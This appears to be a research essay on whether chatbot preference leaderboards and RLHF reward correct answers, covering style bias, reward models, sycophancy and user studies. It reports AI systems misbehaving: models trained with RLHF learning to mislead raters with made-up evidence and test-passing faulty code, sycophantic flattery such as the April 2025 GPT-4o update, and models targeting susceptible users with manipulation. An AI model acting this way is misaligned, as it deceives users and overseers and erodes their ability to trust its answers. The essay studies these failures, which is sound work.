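In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 191 parents and other carers rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about childhood infections. Before reading any answers, they named accuracy and credibility as the most important qualities. However, their satisfaction depended most on how useful and detailed they found an answer. Covering more aspects of the question made no significant difference, and many complained that answers were "too long". The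 study measured accuracy by how correct the answers seemed to the carers, so even a strong link between accuracy and satisfaction would not have shown that they preferred correct answers.

To find out how much of the preference for length or bold text is a bias, researchers would have to vary the presentation while keeping the content the same. Zilinskas and colleagues say they can't tell from their votes, because well-presented answers may also be better answers.

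### From weak votes to a ranking

The earlier invented example of models X and Y showed that weak votes can still rank two models correctly, and that an advantage in style can reverse the order. A formula makes it possible to calculate how large that advantage has to be. Suppose that the chance of a vote for model X over model Y is

$$P(\text{vote for } X) = \sigma(0.5\,c + 1.0\,s), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

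Here *c* is 1 if only X is right, −1 if only Y is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong, and *s* is X's lead in style, which is negative if Y's style is more appealing. The numbers 0.5 and 1.0 are invented. This time, let X be right on 90% of questions and Y on 60%, again independently.

| Which model is right | Share of questions | Votes for X, equal style | Votes for X, Y one unit ahead in style |
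|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | 36% | 62% | 38% |
| Only Y | 6% | 38% | 18% |
| Both or neither | 58% | 50% | 27% |
| **All questions** | 100% | **54%** | **30%** |

With equal style, X wins 54% of the votes. In most comparisons, both models are right or both are wrong, and when only one is right, voters fail to pick it 38% of the time. Even so, X would come out ahead of Y about 99 times in 100 with a thousand votes between them. If Y has a one-unit advantage in style, X wins only 30% of the votes and ranks below Y, although X is still right far more often.

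A much smaller style advantage, 0.15, would be enough for Y to draw level with X in votes, because X's lead in accuracy contributes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15 inside the brackets. In the French data, a lead of one standard deviation corresponds to about 0.10 on the same scale for bold text, 0.08 for length and 0.16 for vocabulary variety. If these associations reflect style alone, an ordinary difference in writing habits could cancel a 30-point difference in accuracy.

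But a weight of 0.5 may be too low. Raters in the experiment with planted errors chose the more accurate answer 77% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.2. With that weight, Y would need a style advantage of about 0.36 to be chosen half the time, slightly more than it would get from a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text, length and vocabulary variety combined.

### Do preference leaderboards rank accurate models higher?

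Researchers can compare a model's preference scores with its scores on benchmarks that have known answers. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) did this for four sizes of Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023. Each size was compared with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three paid raters made each comparison. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks.

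Most of the correlations were strongly positive. But ratings for open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks test open question answering. Ratings for safety and for prompts designed to elicit dishonest or harmful answers correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily, or that the safety tests are poor.

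With only four models, even a correlation of 0.94 is not statistically significant. The models also differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size would correlate. Larger Llama 2 models were generally both more popular and better at benchmarks, but the study can't show whether people would give higher ratings to the more accurate of two models of similar quality.

Zilinskas and colleagues made the comparison with more and newer models. They used rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, to measure how well the order of models on Compar:IA matched their order on several benchmarks. They repeated this with rankings adjusted for formatting alone, and with rankings adjusted for formatting, length and language together.

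| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
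| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

On the two benchmarks with the most models, the French votes correlate fairly well with accuracy. Their correlation with GPQA Diamond (0.75) is nearly as high as with Arena's votes (0.79 for 49 models), although the sets of models differ. A correlation of this size can come largely from the gap between strong and weak models, even if the order of similar models is close to random.

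Using preference rankings to find the more capable model can also lead to large mistakes. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, before any adjustment for style, Gemini 2.5 Flash was in 5th place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 15th, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the Epoch index, 155 to 140. The voters may have had good reasons, since most people don't ask a chatbot to solve difficult science problems, and a faster or simpler answer can suit an ordinary question better.

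### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Leaderboards can adjust for style by estimating how strongly each style feature is associated with winning, then ranking the models as if all answers had the same style. In the invented example, this would restore X's 54% of the votes. Compar:IA makes the adjustment by default. On its live leaderboard, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. In the researchers' fullest analysis, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, as models that use a lot of formatting fell and several more concise ones rose.

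A large change in the ranking doesn't show that the new ranking is more accurate. In the table above, adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Adjusting for all features lowered it for six. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, whose ranks changed dramatically, were not among the models matched with the Epoch index, so the comparison can't show whether those changes were improvements.

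The adjustment works in the invented example because style there has nothing to do with correctness. In practice, a model's greater knowledge may make its answers longer and better organised. The models that Compar:IA's voters preferred used more bold text, lists and headers on average (a correlation of 0.60). This correlation may partly reflect a bias in the votes and partly reflect better answers, and the adjustment removes both effects. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model's rank differs a lot between the two, readers can see that it depends on how style is treated.

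### Careless and inconsistent votes

Some voters click without reading. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) estimated how much this could matter by replacing some of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. They followed three of the 64 models in the set. When 10% of the votes were random, one rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

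Random votes add noise, but they don't systematically favour either model. If X wins 54% of careful votes and a tenth of all votes are random, its expected share falls to 53.6%, and X stays ahead with enough votes. The models in the experiment probably moved because they had close rivals and few votes, since the three together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. More votes would reduce this problem but not the effect of a preference that voters share, so a million votes would still put Y ahead in the example where it has the better style.

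Deliberate manipulation also biases the rankings in one direction. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that 10% of votes came from someone promoting a particular model, each of the three models rose at least four places. They also showed that a program could get past the site's checks for automated voting in October 2024, though they cast only tie votes to avoid distorting the results.

Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes is careless, but a smaller site gives some idea of the possible scale. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day vote held online and at a research conference on language models. The organisers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, along with other unreliable votes, and kept 1,291 of 1,685, or 77%. In a second round they kept 91%. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in the first round, but these only required them to notice that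 one answer was off-topic, so someone could pass while reading too quickly to catch a wrong figure.

Careful voters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect the same rate from people who had a stable preference in each comparison and voted for it 80% of the time.

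Careless votes are hard to filter out by looking for disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, yet their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority on such questions would also remove careful voters.

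## What happens to correctness when a chatbot is trained on preference ratings?

If voters slightly favour the wrong kind of answer, a leaderboard ranks some chatbots too high but doesn't change how they answer. Training a chatbot on those votes pushes it to give more answers of that kind. Correctness can rise or fall, depending on which answers raters favoured and how strongly the developer trains on their choices.

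### The reward model and the RLHF objective

RLHF begins with the reward model, the network that learns to predict raters' choices. For a prompt *x*, let *y_w* be the answer the rater preferred and *y_l* the one they rejected. Training adjusts the reward model *r* to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

𝔼 is the average over all comparisons, and σ is the function from the earlier voting example. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores that answer one point below.

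Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it, and they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The loss is smallest when the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.20 higher, because σ(0.20) is 0.55. A reward model that minimizes the loss therefore learns the raters' bias accurately.

The second stage trains the chatbot to get high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

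$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{base}\big)$$

Here π is the chatbot in training, which gives each possible answer some probability, and π_base is the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every answer, and grows as they diverge. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the chatbot can move further from the starting model to raise its score.

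With unlimited data and perfect training, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{base}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.20 higher than every correction.

| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
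|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

On a leaderboard, the same bias would give the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the votes, however many people voted. Strong training on ratings with this bias can make a chatbot agree with users almost every time.

The same formula applies when raters favour the truth. In the experiment with planted errors, raters who had a preference chose the more accurate answer about 77% of the time. If a chatbot starts out right half the time and training uses that preference, under the formula it ends up right 77% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 2. This assumes that the chatbot can already produce the right answer, because the formula only shifts probability between answers the starting model sometimes gives. For the same reason, training can't amplify agreement with a false belief in a model that never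 agrees with it.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization means training a chatbot past the point where higher scores from the reward model correspond to better answers. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers, and strong training favours the most overrated ones.

Answers can get better before they get worse. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives 0 to 95% of the agreeing answers and 2 to the other 5%, which are unusually charming. The developer uses a method called best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of *N* answers from the chatbot.

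| Answers to choose from, *N* | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answer agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 32 | 1.56 | 56% |
| 128 | 1.96 | 96% |

The score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the change between 4 and 32. On average, the reward model scores corrections higher, at 1 compared with 0.1. But when there are many answers to choose from, they almost always include a charming one. Shapira and colleagues show that the same reversal can happen under the RLHF objective when β is large.

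The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this less likely. It limits how far a bias can grow but doesn't correct it, and it also limits useful changes.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct both before and after training. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers both times, but the wrong answers become more convincing.

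| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 60% |
| **All answers that raters approve** | **65%** | **75%** |
| Raters' verdicts that are mistaken | 25% | 35% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 31% | 40% |

Approval rises by ten points, to 75%, with no gain in correctness. It would also reach 75% if the share of correct answers rose to 70% and raters judged as before. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell these two cases apart.

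Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

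Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model built from people's verdicts on the same kind of task and the other using a reward model built from Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

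| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

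The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. In the first, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random, although they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, such as statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

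In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, rather than ordinary preference training, may explain much of the result. During the question-answering training, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not check which option was right. The chatbot received only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 86% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue better.

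They then repeated the Arena-vote experiment with the full passage, a newer Llama model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other question-answering experiment, retrain the programming model, or recruit human raters, so those parts of the original result are in doubt but have not been directly retested.

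The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters often can't check a long text in the time they have. That concern is realistic, but the paper called its method a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention the cuts. Its results come from training in which the reward contained almost no information about correctness. How often commercial training comes close to this is unknown.

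*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, also traces the problem to what raters can see. It proves that when raters see only part of what a system did, under certain conditions RLHF always produces a system that makes its performance look better than it was, takes extra steps to impress the rater, or does both. This can happen even when raters are willing to reward good work.

### Do ratings reward agreement with the user?

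The best-studied fault that preference training might cause is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that all five chatbots tested tailored their answers to the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

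Sharma and colleagues tested whether ratings encouraged this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

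The researchers also tested 266 misconceptions, comparing a correction of each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, picked from 4,096 attempts. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but scored agreement higher in 45% of the hardest cases. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was hard.

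A larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. The researchers point out that a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. They used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset, and Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries.

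| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. The large Arena figure in the last row is the clearest evidence of a harmful bias. The Community Alignment figure has the opposite sign, which suggests that the bias depends on the raters and on what they rate. Even justified agreement can cause problems in training, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to score agreement highly in general.

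Shapira and colleagues checked whether reward models had learned this. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As *N* grew, best-of-N made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

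This could help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects from optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model. Choosing the answer the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates (best-of-N sampling) made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. A reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts as well as the method.

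Shapira and colleagues also suggest that ratings will be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt does the rating, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will tend to think the correction is wrong. They present this as an untested conjecture. Arena's raters write their own prompts, and its high figure for invalid claims fits the conjecture, but supports it only weakly because the datasets differ in many other ways.

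*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent chatbots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over several turns of conversation and found that they were still often sycophantic. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy, but made seven of the eight significantly more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. The results do not show which part of the models' training is responsible for these behaviors.

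### Biases that reward models add

A reward model can also differ from the preferences of the people it learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The paper compared the majority's choices with the scores of four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences.

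The reward models exaggerated people's liking for jargon and vague claims the most, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They disagreed least on list formatting, at about 15% of pairs. People like lists, so the reward models had learned a real preference in that case, whether or not lists make an answer more accurate.

Agreement with the user is harder to classify. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of individual pairs. They had learned roughly how often people choose flattery, but not in which cases. Chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a chatbot could therefore make sycophancy worse.

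Some of the exaggeration may start with small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and for lists they did so 65.5% of the time. A reward model can lower its loss slightly by scoring jargon higher, even if the raters chose those answers for another reason, such as the expertise behind them. It then also scores an ordinary answer higher when someone adds jargon to it. In the edited pairs, the five features on average correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

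Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement rose slightly for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had rewarded flattery a little less than people did. Making a reward model match people removes only the errors the model has added, so if people reward a false answer, a model that matches them perfectly will reward it too.

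### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

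The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had often found the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, so it is unclear from this episode how much effect the thumbs data had alone.

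OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A chatbot trained to be more pleasing will probably please users in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. Only a test with a different standard could have revealed the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures for the model's accuracy, so the episode is evidence about flattery and bad advice more than about factual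 errors.

Training on user feedback can also harm a small group of users without much effect on the averages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that language models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average approval rate would be a very weak check on this kind of failure. The experiment shows that it can happen, but simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the size of the risk in real products remains uncertain.

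### Does training for warmth cause errors?

If people prefer friendly answers, preference training will probably make chatbots friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether friendliness itself reduces accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had each one rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They didn't use preference ratings or RLHF.

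The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it reached 11 when the user stated a false belief. Expressions of sadness also widened the gap. The published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the preprint's averages for each test.

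General ability hardly changed, though one small model scored lower on a test of broad knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warm style caused the errors.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It compared training on warm and ordinary replies from the same public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that much of the loss in accuracy came from the change of data. Ordinary replies are a better control here than cold ones, because learning a terse, direct style might itself reduce some errors and hide the harm done by the data. Still, the cold models show that training on those conversations doesn't always lower accuracy.

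The same paper also trained models by reinforcement learning with empathy as the goal, which is closer to what preference training might do. The models became more empathetic, but worse at recalling facts and at stating their beliefs honestly. So there is evidence that both kinds of training do some harm, though how much depends on the method and the task. Neither study shows that raters would choose a warm but mistaken answer over a cooler, correct one.

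### When preference training improves accuracy

Preference training can also make chatbots more accurate. In the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, training with a reward model that had learned from Arena votes raised accuracy by 23 points, even though the voters had never judged answers about the passages in the test. The reward model had apparently learned enough about accuracy from these votes that, once it could see the passage, it made the chatbot more accurate.

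The studies of sycophancy contain similar evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that truthful answers were more likely to be preferred, and that using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among several answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured correcting the user on most of the prompts they tested. These findings are good reasons to expect preference training to help on many questions, particularly where raters or the reward model can recognise the right answer. Sharma and colleagues also note that RLHF improves people's ratings of answer quality, but higher ratings alone don't show whether the answers are more accurate.

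Preference ratings don't cause every fault in a trained chatbot. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points.

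Developers also use rewards that do not come from ratings. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like an answer. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and when a chatbot is trained on such checks, much of its accuracy and some of its errors may come from them. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the automatic check was too weak. Their model earned the full reward for any program that passed the two easiest tests, and one of its programs passed every test that the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

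## Do people get more right with the chatbot they rate higher?

The few studies that measured both people's ratings of chatbots and how well people did with them suggest that ratings are a poor guide to which chatbot helps people most, though none settles the question. Hersh and Turpin compared search systems' batch scores with what searchers achieved. The equivalent test for chatbots needs a model's benchmark accuracy, people's ratings of it, and how well they do on a task with it. Most studies lack at least one of these, and many have only the ratings. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on people's reports of their own views and use.

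### Programmers and coding assistants

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked without AI. Everyone else used one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code while the programmer types. Hidden tests checked whether each program was correct. As signs of preference, the researchers recorded how often people accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and asked them to rate the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

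The table lists three kinds of model in order of their benchmark scores. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

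People worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version on the HumanEval programming problems, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. People did not complete significantly more tasks with any of the models. In the first search experiment, too, a large lead in batch scores came with an uncertain gain for searchers, and both confidence intervals are wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

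Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences did not follow their performance. That conclusion depends heavily on CodeLlama-34b, which people liked least although they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. GPT-3.5 came first in both preference and speed. The complaints about CodeLlama-34b were reasonable, since its chat version took about twice as long to reply as the others and its autocomplete often ignored the surrounding code, but these faults didn't measurably slow people down. Each model had only about 25 to 35 users per version, and nobody tried more than one, so the ratings may partly reflect differences between the groups.

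### Choosing the more helpful plan

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, later tested preferences between single answers. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The plans explained how to find the answer without giving it away. Each of the 126 participants chose the plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random. They had three minutes to follow it, with a calculator or a Wikipedia search.

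The researchers combined people's accuracy and speed into one measure of how helpful each plan was, adjusting for each person's skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, when chance would give 50%. Six reward models did little better, at 51% to 60%.

These figures probably understate how well people judge the plans. Only about seven people used each plan, so the measure of helpfulness is unreliable. Suppose one plan's true rate of leading to the right answer was 75% and the other's was 60%. With seven attempts each, the better plan would have the higher accuracy only about 63% of the time. The plans would tie about 19% of the time, and the worse plan would come out ahead about 18% of the time. In that last case, even a perfect judge would seem wrong.

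Balepur and colleagues assigned the plans at random, so a second comparison avoids this problem. It compares people who received the plan they had chosen with people who received the other one. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. Either people could not tell which plan would help them, or most pairs of plans were about equally helpful.

For some questions, the choice of plan clearly did matter. One question was how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game. Most people preferred a plan that added up the points for all the games before dividing, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right, while everyone who first worked out the points for a single game did. Some faults in the plans appeared only when people used them. One popular plan had people use a single search to find the country where a team's sport originated, and this led one of them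 to an irrelevant page.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. In most of them, the person, or an AI agent following the same plan, had carried out a valid step badly. So a correct answer can fail to help because the user doesn't apply it properly.

### Medical advice that got lost in conversation

The same problem was much larger in a randomized study of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants named the conditions that might be the cause and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

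When given the full descriptions, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models chose it at most 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models were far better at naming a relevant condition, and for that task the researchers could trace where the information was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
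|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the user at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the chatbot users', which puts the control group's success rate at no more than about 48%.

The first problem was that users gave the chatbot incomplete information. The opening message left out important details in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

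The second loss came when users picked from the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions. Similarly, people in the Sheffield search experiment rejected over half of the relevant documents they examined. The scoring may also explain part of the gap between models and users. It counted an answer as correct if any listed condition matched, which favored longer lists, and users' lists were short.

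The models' accuracy on medical exam questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well users did. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which situations real people would find difficult.

Although the study shows that accurate models do not always make their users accurate, it does not show that preference ratings mislead. Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbots and how likely they were to recommend them, but nobody compared the three models. A chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might have won more votes and also led to better decisions.

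The results also come from 2024 models and people without medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits, which probably reduces both kinds of loss.

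### Who checks a chatbot's answer?

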